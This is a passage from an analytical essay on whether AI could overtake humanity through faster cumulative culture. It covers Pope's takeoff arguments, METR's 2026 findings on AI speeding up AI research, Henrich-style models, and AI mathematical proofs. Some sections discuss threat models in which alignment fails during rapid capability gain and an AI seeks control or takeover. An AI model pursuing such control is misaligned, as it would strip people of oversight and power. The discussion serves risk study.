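Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AIs might do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or an AI might seek out training data that gives it new abilities, such as biological data that it gathers and analyses much faster than human scientists can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. Mowshowitz answers that AIs doing research and gathering data closely resemble humans teaching humans, the process that Pope credits with the human leap. If an AI could do a human researcher's job at an AI's speed and in many copies, he sees no reason why research would not go orders of magnitude faster.

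In the rejoinder, Pope explains how a model can surpass its training data. The model produces many outputs, and developers use a test to select the better ones and train the next version on them. Each round helps as long as better outputs score higher on the test. This process can go very far in chess, Go and formal proof, but no such test exists for most scientific theories or military strategies, and the scores eventually stop tracking real quality. Pope therefore expects an AI to need fresh data from each new field it enters. Byrnes thinks this underrates judgement, since some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and the data they need is often already published.

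Evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research has emerged since 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

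The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae reports that METR itself warns that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is. Outsiders also cannot examine the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thinks the report "is missing too much".

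Other measures are higher but less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. There is less detail about other labs. The Random Archivist's *2027* (2026), a personal newsletter, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

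The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about what results from attributing 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their forecasts had hardly moved. At that time, even the most aggressive forecaster gave less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November.

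In the November update, every author now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations dated the AI researcher to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

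The METR report influenced these forecasts more than anything else did, so they do not independently confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat that possibility as the baseline. But the speed-up did not surprise him. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that Anthropic had already published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 with earlier models, while the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

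So far this looks like Pope's research route, and it is much less abrupt than the human leap. Reaching a pace of progress 126,000 times faster than the old one would take about 17 doublings. People also still lead the work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The sharp acceleration that Pope thought possible when AI contributes more than people do may therefore still be ahead. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding.

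Pope's comparison also leaves out calendar time. Culture overtook genes over tens of thousands of years. A far smaller acceleration, if it arrived within a year or two, could leave people much less time to respond. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

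### Whether alignment would keep up

A fast takeoff is a sharp left turn only if alignment fails along the way, and Pope expects alignment mostly to hold. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, although the researchers behind the advances had not tried to keep the techniques working. He makes an exception for methods that rely on the details of a model's internal structure, and he is more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because a model gets its values largely from its data. Mowshowitz replies that the techniques had worked on models of roughly similar ability, whereas people who fear a sharp left turn expect them to fail at a much higher level of ability.

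Byrnes proposes a new analogy that avoids Pope's complaint about evolution but keeps the worry. In it, a demigod named Ev designed the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wanted people to leave many descendants, so she gave them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives, and the design worked when she tested it in Africa. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal birth control and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev corresponds to a developer who carefully chooses an AI's drives, and a human lifetime corresponds to a training run, so the analogy involves no wasteful search across generations. The drives have not changed, but people have invented options that Ev never tested them on.

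Developers can watch their AIs, whereas Ev spent the whole time on Mount Olympus, and Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a real difference. He also gives the optimists' argument that people have preferences about things nobody can yet do. Someone can oppose creating a super-plague without knowing how to make one, so an AI that has absorbed human preferences could apply them to its own inventions. Byrnes is still mostly pessimistic, because he doubts that people will keep up with AIs that develop new ideas on their own, or that an AI will stay obedient as its understanding of the world repeatedly changes.

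If Pope is right about the bottleneck, anyone who predicts a sharp left turn has to argue for it from how developers build and train AI, not from human evolution. This objection applies to one analogy and doesn't show that AI is safe. Evidence for safety would have to come from alignment methods that keep working as models improve. In 2023 Pope suggested a simple test for this, which involves choosing an alignment technique, applying a new capability technique to the same model and measuring whether the alignment gets worse.

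## The case that AI inherits human culture and adds to it faster

Pope's argument removes one reason to expect a sudden jump, but it leaves open how fast AI systems can accumulate knowledge from here. Several researchers and writers think they could do it much faster than people. If culture gave humans their power over other animals, a population that accumulates culture faster than humans could gain a similar power over them. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which at its strongest has four steps:

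1. A model's training text gives it a large share of the knowledge that people have built up.
2. Developers can copy its weights exactly, so every new instance starts with everything the model learned in training.
3. Instances can work on different problems at the same time and pool what they find out.
4. A new generation of models takes months to arrive, while a human generation takes about 25 years.

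The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the people who could build one died. An AI model can preserve what it has learned after the people who knew it die, as long as someone keeps the file of its weights.

### Shared weights and speech

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this view. In the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he says text is good training material because people have spent a long time abstracting interesting concepts from experience, and those concepts show up in their words. The pixels of a picture are much further from the knowledge anyone wants. A model that learns from text therefore gets the concepts without repeating the work of forming them. But Hinton thinks a model would learn about space and objects more efficiently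 by seeing and handling things.

Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that hardware determines what happens to knowledge after it is learned. Digital computers use a lot of energy and require precise manufacturing, but any of them can run exactly the same model. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does, but its knowledge would work only on that machine and would be lost when it failed. A newer machine could acquire that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs. AI developers use a similar method, called distillation, to train one model on another's outputs. Humans pass on knowledge this way through education, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

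Digital copies of a model can share what they learn faster than people can by talking. Thousands of copies start with the same weights, and each computes changes to its weights from different data. All the copies then apply the average of these changes, so each benefits from data that only one of them processed. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits this way. Lecture notes titled *Hinton* give his figure for speech as about 100 bits a sentence. By that figure, a trillion bits would be ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of nonstop speech at one sentence every five seconds. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton concludes that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us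 at sharing information".

These figures exaggerate the advantage, because a trillion bits is the size of the message, not the amount of new knowledge in it. A book of a million characters holds at most about eight million bits, and an instance that has read only that book cannot have learned more than that from it, even if it adjusts a trillion weights. People can also send one another the book quickly, but each of them has to study it from page one, whereas one instance can do the reading for all the others. That advantage is still enormous for a skill that takes ten years to learn.

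*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique in OhmyNews, objects that the chatbots people use do not learn this way, because their weights stay fixed after release. The article also argues that copies may disagree, with one copy's experience favouring a higher value for a weight and another's favouring a lower one. This is a minor problem during training, because averaging resolves the disagreement at every step. Developers already use this method to spread training over thousands of chips. Disagreements are harder to resolve when copies have trained separately for a long time and their weights have diverged.

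The point about released products is a better objection. To pool their working experience through their weights, instances would need continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns while in use. Without it, they can still leave notes and code for one another, or developers can train the next model on records of their work. Researchers have to measure how much knowledge survives those routes.

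### From copies to a civilisation

Ngo had already argued in his 2020 essay that copies of a general AI would matter more than the original. Running an AI costs far less than training it, so anyone who trains a general AI can afford to run many copies. The copies could divide up a hard task, learn from one another's discoveries and solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Ngo called such a group a collective AGI and expected superintelligence to take this form by default. He credited the rise of civilisation over the last ten thousand years to people's ability to learn from one another. He saw little reason to think that humans had reached the limit of that ability, and thought an AI might surpass humans at it by more than humans surpass chimpanzees.

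Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Henrich about cultural evolution, applies this idea to business in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs able to do almost anything a person can. After training one outstanding engineer, the company could run a million copies. Because the copies share the cost of training, it could afford to give them the equivalent of several doctorates and detailed knowledge of every system it owns. It could also copy whole teams whose members work well together.

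Patel's imagined AI firm would have at its centre an AI he calls "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive relies on summaries passed up through many layers of management. Mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned from every customer and every engineering decision. Patel quotes Henrich on collective brains and says human social learning has a "terrible handicap" because brains do not allow copying and pasting. He expects AI firms to speed up cultural evolution because they would have enormous populations and transmit knowledge perfectly.

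Patel takes another point from Gwern, who asks why the best companies do not clone themselves and take over every industry. Gwern answers that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. An AI firm could copy its entire staff and its way of working, so competition between firms would favour successful ways of working much as natural selection favours useful genes. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would operate. The essay also assumes AIs that can already do nearly every human job, and gives no evidence about when such AIs will arrive.

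Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that current AIs are "kind of like the cavemen of AI". Prehistoric people were anatomically the same as people today, but they did not build nuclear reactors or go to the Moon. Brown attributes the difference to billions of humans cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He expects that billions of AIs doing the same would produce things far beyond what present AIs can. His comparison understates the position of current AIs in one respect, because they can already read what human civilisation has written down.

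AI systems are also less isolated than they were in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in a few days. Brown attributed less than a tenth of that success to the agents' working together and most of it to the strength of the model. The agents also worked together for only a few days, which is far short of a civilisation in which each generation builds on the work of earlier ones.

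### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI systems doing research could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. The estimate combines a roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability with about 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for running models. As an example of falling costs, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

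Suppose that AI research effort has just caught up with human effort, so that each counts as one unit. If the trends continue, the total after two years is:

25² + 1.04² ≈ 626 units

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Progress increases less than proportionally with research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. But the argument requires only about a tenfold speedup in progress from a several hundredfold increase in effort, so its conclusion could still hold if both problems greatly reduced the returns. The assumption that AIs can do the whole of a researcher's job is more doubtful. The calculation depends on it because any tasks the AIs could not do would hold up the rest.

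### Henrich's model with an AI population

We can use Henrich's model of Tasmania to see which of the four steps matters most. In the model, average skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N), where N is the number of learners, α is the typical loss in copying, and β is how much learners' results vary. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI systems, so the values below are only illustrations.

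Take 10,000 people with α = 7, β = 1 and a generation of 25 years. Their skill changes in that time by:

−7 + 0.577 + 9.210 ≈ 2.79

Now take 10,000 AI instances with the same β, no loss in copying and a new generation every six months. There are 50 generations in 25 years, so the gain is:

50 × (0.577 + 9.210) ≈ 489

The AI population gains about 175 times as much as people do. Shorter generations account for a factor of 50 and better copying for a factor of about 3.5. How much better copying contributes depends heavily on how hard the skill is for people. If α is 9, people gain 0.79 per generation and the AI population gains about 620 times as much. If α is 10, people gradually lose the skill while the AI population keeps improving.

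Population size matters much less than either. Increasing the AI population from 10,000 to a million raises its gain by less than half, to about 720. This counts against Patel's view that population size is the key input, at least in a model where everyone works on the same skill. A passage on the Dwarkesh Podcast site gives a similar reason for diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, but the millionth would be unlikely to learn anything important that the others had missed. A reply on the same page argues that research is different, because even a billionth copy of a researcher might discover something new.

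The figure of 175 has a more serious flaw. It comes from setting α to zero and leaving β at 1, which means the typical learner exactly matches the expert but results still vary as widely as they do among human apprentices. Copying a file of weights also removes that variation, so both α and β are zero. In Henrich's model, skill then never changes, so ten thousand perfect copies would be no better after 50 generations.

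So an AI population has to get its variation from somewhere else. The table shows how much the result depends on this and on how long each round of improvement takes.

| Population of 10,000 | α | β | Years per generation | Gain in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 1 | 25 | 2.79 |
| AI with human variation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 489 |
| AI with no variation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI with a tenth of human variation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 49 |
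| AI with a tenth of human variation and slow feedback | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.9 |

With six-month generations, the AI population would match people even if its results varied less than 1 per cent as much as theirs. Most of its advantage would disappear if its generations lasted five years and its results varied little.

### Exploration and experiments

Developers can create variation deliberately by having instances of an AI system try different approaches to the same problem, or by training them on different data, and can then make exact copies of whichever does best. Unlike Henrich's Tasmanians, who could not separate exploring from copying, an AI population could in principle explore any number of approaches and keep everything it found.

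But an AI system has to explore in useful directions. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) regard this as the main unsolved problem in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They argue that progress in AI increasingly depends on generating new data instead of absorbing what exists. Imitation cannot do this, because it can only copy behaviour already in the data. A model that trains naively on its own output loses the rarer cases and produces a narrower range of material for the next round. An agent that learns by trial and error in a small, unchanging world soon settles into a routine and encounters nothing new.

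Their proposed solution is "compounding innovation", in which each advance changes the environment for everyone else and gives them something new to learn. When cheetahs get faster, for example, their prey come under pressure to get faster too. In 2024 they judged that systems of many AI agents still could not keep such a process going. Brown told Latent Space that the obvious method, having AIs compete against one another, is not enough. In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and self-play tends towards a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat. In a field such as mathematics, where "not losing" is not the aim, the same kind of training can lead to very odd behaviour.

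The Navier–Stokes result fits Pope's view that AI systems can go well beyond their training data when there is a way to test which answers are better. It is harder to tell which of a thousand business strategies is best, and Patel concedes that an AI firm's internal plans would need correction from profits and losses in a real market, which provide slower feedback than a test.

Some knowledge also requires an experiment, however good the reasoning. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of the double-slit experiment, which helped bring about quantum physics. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before it could not have predicted the result. Brown points out that it takes a long time to find out whether a drug extends human life, and that although researchers can run many trials at once, they often need one set of results before they can design the next. He considers such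 delays the strongest argument that advanced AI will take longer than expected. They slow AI research too, because a model that works on a problem for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven for this reason. They expect the greatest acceleration in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in particle physics or drug development. Building factories and power stations also takes time. An AI population might therefore be generations ahead of people in software but only a few years ahead in medicine.

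### Why the cultural account increases the concern

On the cultural account, humans overtook other apes by transmitting and accumulating knowledge better, so AIs might overtake humans in the same way even if each instance were no cleverer than a good human researcher. If human dominance came from individual intelligence instead, an AI about as intelligent as a person would be about as dangerous as a person, and the threat would begin only when some AI was far more intelligent. Hanson doubts that a single project would get far ahead of its competitors, but the AI population could accumulate knowledge faster than people do even if many rival developers each owned part of it.

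People would also have to respond at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about new weapons and people using AI to seize power, as well as about AI taking over. AI advisers might help, but human brains and institutional timetables would still limit how fast anyone could decide. Patel sees the same problem in his imagined company, where the AI managers would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

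The cultural account explains how AIs could gain power, but it doesn't show that they would use it against people. That conclusion also requires Ngo's premise that their goals would conflict with human ones. An AI that learns from human culture also learns human moral ideas, but it could know what people value without sharing those values. Hinton suggests that digital minds may be less prone to religion and war because they are immortal and did not evolve. He still thinks that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control, so the most urgent research question is how to make sure that it never wants control.

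By late 2025, his proposed answer was to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. He told Zhao that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He had favored this approach for only a few months, and he acknowledged that maternal instincts had taken an enormous amount of evolution to produce.

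## The case that language models transmit culture without advancing it

An AI population could outpace human culture only if it produced new knowledge, because even perfect copying adds none. Some researchers doubt that language models can produce any. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans class these models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which help people use what others have already learned. If they are right, a language model is no more a rival to humanity than a library catalogue is, and the comparison with a second species is mistaken.

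Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural if it changes how ideas take form outside the mind, as they must in speech, diagrams or demonstrations to pass from one person to another. Printing did this, but steam power did not, although it transformed society. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote letters and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They also compare models to markets, since both condense information and lose detail in the process. A price reduces what many producers and buyers know to one number, and a model reduces an enormous body of text to something people can question and rework.

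Farrell and his co-authors argued that such a technology cannot advance culture by itself because progress needs innovation as well as imitation. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they wrote, which is close to Boyd and colleagues' finding that a population of pure copiers gains nothing from copying. People innovate by acting on the world, noticing when the results contradict their beliefs, and revising those beliefs. Training on text rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true, and Farrell and his co-authors thought this was why models make things up. They did not expect more data and computing power to help. They accepted that an artificial system could seek the truth in principle, since brains do, but in March 2025 they thought every existing system was very far from doing so.

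Language models can do harm even if they only transmit culture. Farrell and colleagues point out that eighteenth-century improvements in printing helped bring about the French Revolution. They worry that the few companies that own the models will take the gains from the many people who wrote the training text. They also worry that culture will become more uniform, because models are most accurate about what is most common in their training data.

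### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested the distinction in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* by comparing language models with children. To measure innovation, they set a goal and took away the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, participants could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot works, because one can trace around it. In a second version, meant to measure imitation, participants chose the object that went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

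The study tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The children watched animations, while the models received a text description that listed the three options in each of the six possible orders. The table gives the percentage of expected answers.

| | Which object goes best with the tool? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
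| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

GPT-4 nearly matched adults at recognising associations but scored about 20 points below them at finding new uses. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored well below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that association was leading it to the wrong object.

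A second set of tests used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are on it. Because the machine and the word are inventions, nobody can solve the problem by remembering what other people know. Four-year-olds experimented with the blocks and worked out which ones were blickets. The researchers then described the children's own observations to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, none of which found the right general rule.

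The blicket result is weaker evidence for the cultural technology view than it seems. Yiu and colleagues exempt reinforcement learning systems from their claim about imitation because these systems act on a world and learn from what happens. But two reinforcement learning programs also did badly on the blicket test, even after training on every possible rule. The test therefore showed that children did better than the AI of 2023, but not that the AI did worse because it learned from text.

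The tool results soon went out of date. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) noted that GPT-4 had scored closer to the children than the children had to the adults, and nobody takes the children's results to mean that they cannot innovate. The researchers wrote 20 new problems, so that no model could have seen the answers, and added a second misleading object to each. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's later model GPT-4o scored about 12 points below 100 British adults. When told to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85 per cent, compared with the adults' 85.8. In a second experiment with new participants, it scored 86 per cent and people scored 88.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With nine objects to choose from, people had a clearer lead, scoring 79 per cent to GPT-4o's 71, but in that condition the researchers did not ask the model to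 assess each object.

The models' explanations show what had improved. In one problem, the task was to carry water without a glass, and the best object available was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 10 per cent of the time, and its explanation was that a swimming cap is for keeping water out. GPT-4o chose correctly every time, and explained that a cap that keeps water out will also keep it in when turned over. The 2023 tests were designed to detect this kind of reasoning about causes, and GPT-4o produced it without ever having handled physical objects. But choosing the best of four objects is much less demanding than inventing a tool, so neither the early failures nor the later successes are much evidence about scientific discovery.

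### What text leaves out

Both OpenAI models failed one of the 20 problems, which asked for the best tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Four in five people chose the correct answer, a ruler. The models usually chose a vegetable peeler, with the explanation that a ruler is not sharp enough. A ruler is too blunt to cut most things, but its thin, hard edge will go through a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. This is only one question, but it illustrates a kind of knowledge that people rarely write down because almost everyone has it.

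Text conveys explicit knowledge well, such as a theorem, a date or the order of steps in a recipe, but it is much worse at conveying skill. The Polar Inuit remembered the kayak but could not build one. An apprentice boatbuilder watches someone's hands, copies them and gets corrected, and most of this is never written down. Shalizi counts demonstrations and bodily practice among the forms culture takes as it passes between minds, and a model trained on text learns about them only from people's descriptions.

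Other knowledge is missing because few people have written about it. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues report that language models struggle to represent languages and communities with little training text. If members of those communities use the models to edit their writing, the models could make it less distinctive. Published research has a similar gap because scientists mostly report what worked and leave out the failed attempts that taught them what to avoid.

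The limits of learning from text vary by field. Reading alone can't prepare someone to perform surgery or hunt seals safely. Mathematicians also learn from colleagues which problems seem promising, but everything needed to check a proof can be written down. We should therefore expect AI systems that learn from text to go furthest in mathematics and programming, and to have more trouble with crafts and laboratory work.

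In an online discussion of Henrich's ideas, two commenters disagreed about what language models imply about human cultural learning. One thought that cultural learning must be much weaker than Henrich claims, because models had absorbed a vast amount of culture and were still nowhere near as capable as humans. The same commenter allowed that cultural learning might explain most of what AI could do before OpenAI's o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering. The other replied that a larger network improves only up to a point unless its training data grows too, and that the data is a product of culture. On this view, even the reasoning models learned how to reason from examples that people had written. The first commenter then conceded that the inference from language models was unjustified.

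It was right to concede this, because a model that lacks some human ability may lack it only because the relevant part of culture never reached it. The premise is also outdated, as AI systems now surpass people at many tasks. But the reply shows only that language models depend on culture, which hardly anyone disputes. It leaves open how much of their ability comes from the culture and how much from the learner, and a small network given the same text would learn far less. Language models are better evidence that a learner without a body can get a surprising amount of practical knowledge from text, including what to do with a swimming cap.

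### Discoveries without a human example

AI systems had made discoveries long before language models became popular. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go players and then improved by playing against itself. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it had estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky cited as an example against Chollet, used no human games. According to *Machine culture*, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovering human strategies and then finding better ones.

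This does not contradict Gopnik and her colleagues, because AlphaGo Zero was not a language model. It learned by trial and error, using wins and losses to judge which ideas were good. AlphaGo Zero does show that a machine can add something new to a human tradition without first inheriting it. Brinkmann and his colleagues made much the same distinction in 2023, contrasting AlphaGo with language models, which they thought mainly learned to reproduce what people had already made.

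Farrell and Shalizi were still defending the view in 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, they describe language models as "coarse-grainings" of text, or summaries that keep the main patterns and lose the details. Developers train the models to do well on average, which makes them worse in rare situations and with anything genuinely new. Farrell and Shalizi grant that people can set up the models to produce something loosely like human reasoning.

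Then, within about a month, AI systems settled three well-known open problems:

- On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is like the more familiar determinant without the minus signs. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly by taking short cuts. The theorem shows that no such short cut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications has to grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.
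- Earlier that month, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that it found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much quantum computers can help with yes-or-no questions about random data. For most inputs, they cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.
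- In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into a match for the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this fails.

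These results, like the Navier–Stokes solution in September, refute the claim that AI systems of this kind can only find and rearrange what people already know. The existing literature contained no example of an exotic four-dimensional sphere. Human proofs are also new arrangements of known steps, so a defender of the claim could not dismiss the AI proofs by describing them that way. If rearrangement includes answering a question that specialists had failed to answer for almost half a century, it includes much of what people call innovation.

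One can still defend the narrower claim that learning to predict text does not by itself give a system a way to tell truth from falsehood. Training on checkable problems does provide one, since a proof checker rejects a bad step however many people have written that it is correct. Yiu and colleagues had always made an exception for systems that learn from the consequences of their actions, and mathematical AI has come to resemble those systems. But the narrower claim no longer describes the systems that companies are building, which are the ones the argument from human dominance is about.

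The view is also still right that these discoveries owe a great deal to other people. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, the 2026 systems started with a large share of human mathematics. People had defined the permanent, the quantum computer and the four-dimensional sphere, and had decided that the questions about them were worth asking. The AI systems inherited a body of knowledge and added to it, which is how cumulative culture works among humans. This supports the argument that AI can take part in cumulative culture more than the argument that it only transmits it. However, the proofs do not show that AI can make comparable discoveries in fields that depend on physical experiments.

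### Machine culture

*Machine culture*, which Henrich co-wrote, treats culture as an evolutionary process that needs variation, transmission and selection. People come up with different ideas, pass them on, and adopt some more than others. Between 1300 and 1600, for example, the arrival of gunpowder from China added variation in Europe, the printing press improved transmission, and renewed interest in classical ideals changed which ideas people selected.

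Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines affect the variation, transmission and selection of culture, and they call culture that machines mediate or generate "machine culture". Recommendation systems on social media influence selection by determining what people see. Chatbots transmit what earlier generations wrote. Programs such as AlphaGo create variation by trying far more possibilities than a person could. Thomas Edison tested more than 6,000 materials for the filament of a light bulb, while AlphaGo Zero played nearly 5 million games. Gopnik and her colleagues held that language models contribute to transmission but leave variation to people, but the 2026 proofs show that AI systems can now contribute to both.

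Machine discoveries can also become part of human culture. The quality of professional Go players' decisions, as measured by a superhuman program, hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The players also began to make moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier human players, so they were not simply copying.

Go professionals study for years, so it was uncertain whether ordinary people would pick up a machine's discovery and keep it after the machine was gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, with 1,155 participants. Each player made ten moves through a network of points joined by links, and each link gained or lost points. The obvious strategy was to take the best link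 available at every step, which earned at most 200 points a move. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points, which opened the way to links worth 400 points each:

obvious strategy = 10 × 200 = 2,000 points

better strategy = 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were small reinforcement learning programs, not language models. Each program had found the better strategy after about five minutes of training. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines but not which ones. They watched that player solve four networks, copied the moves and tried the same networks themselves. Then they recorded solutions to new networks for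 the next generation to learn from. No player saw the same network twice, so memorising a route did not help.

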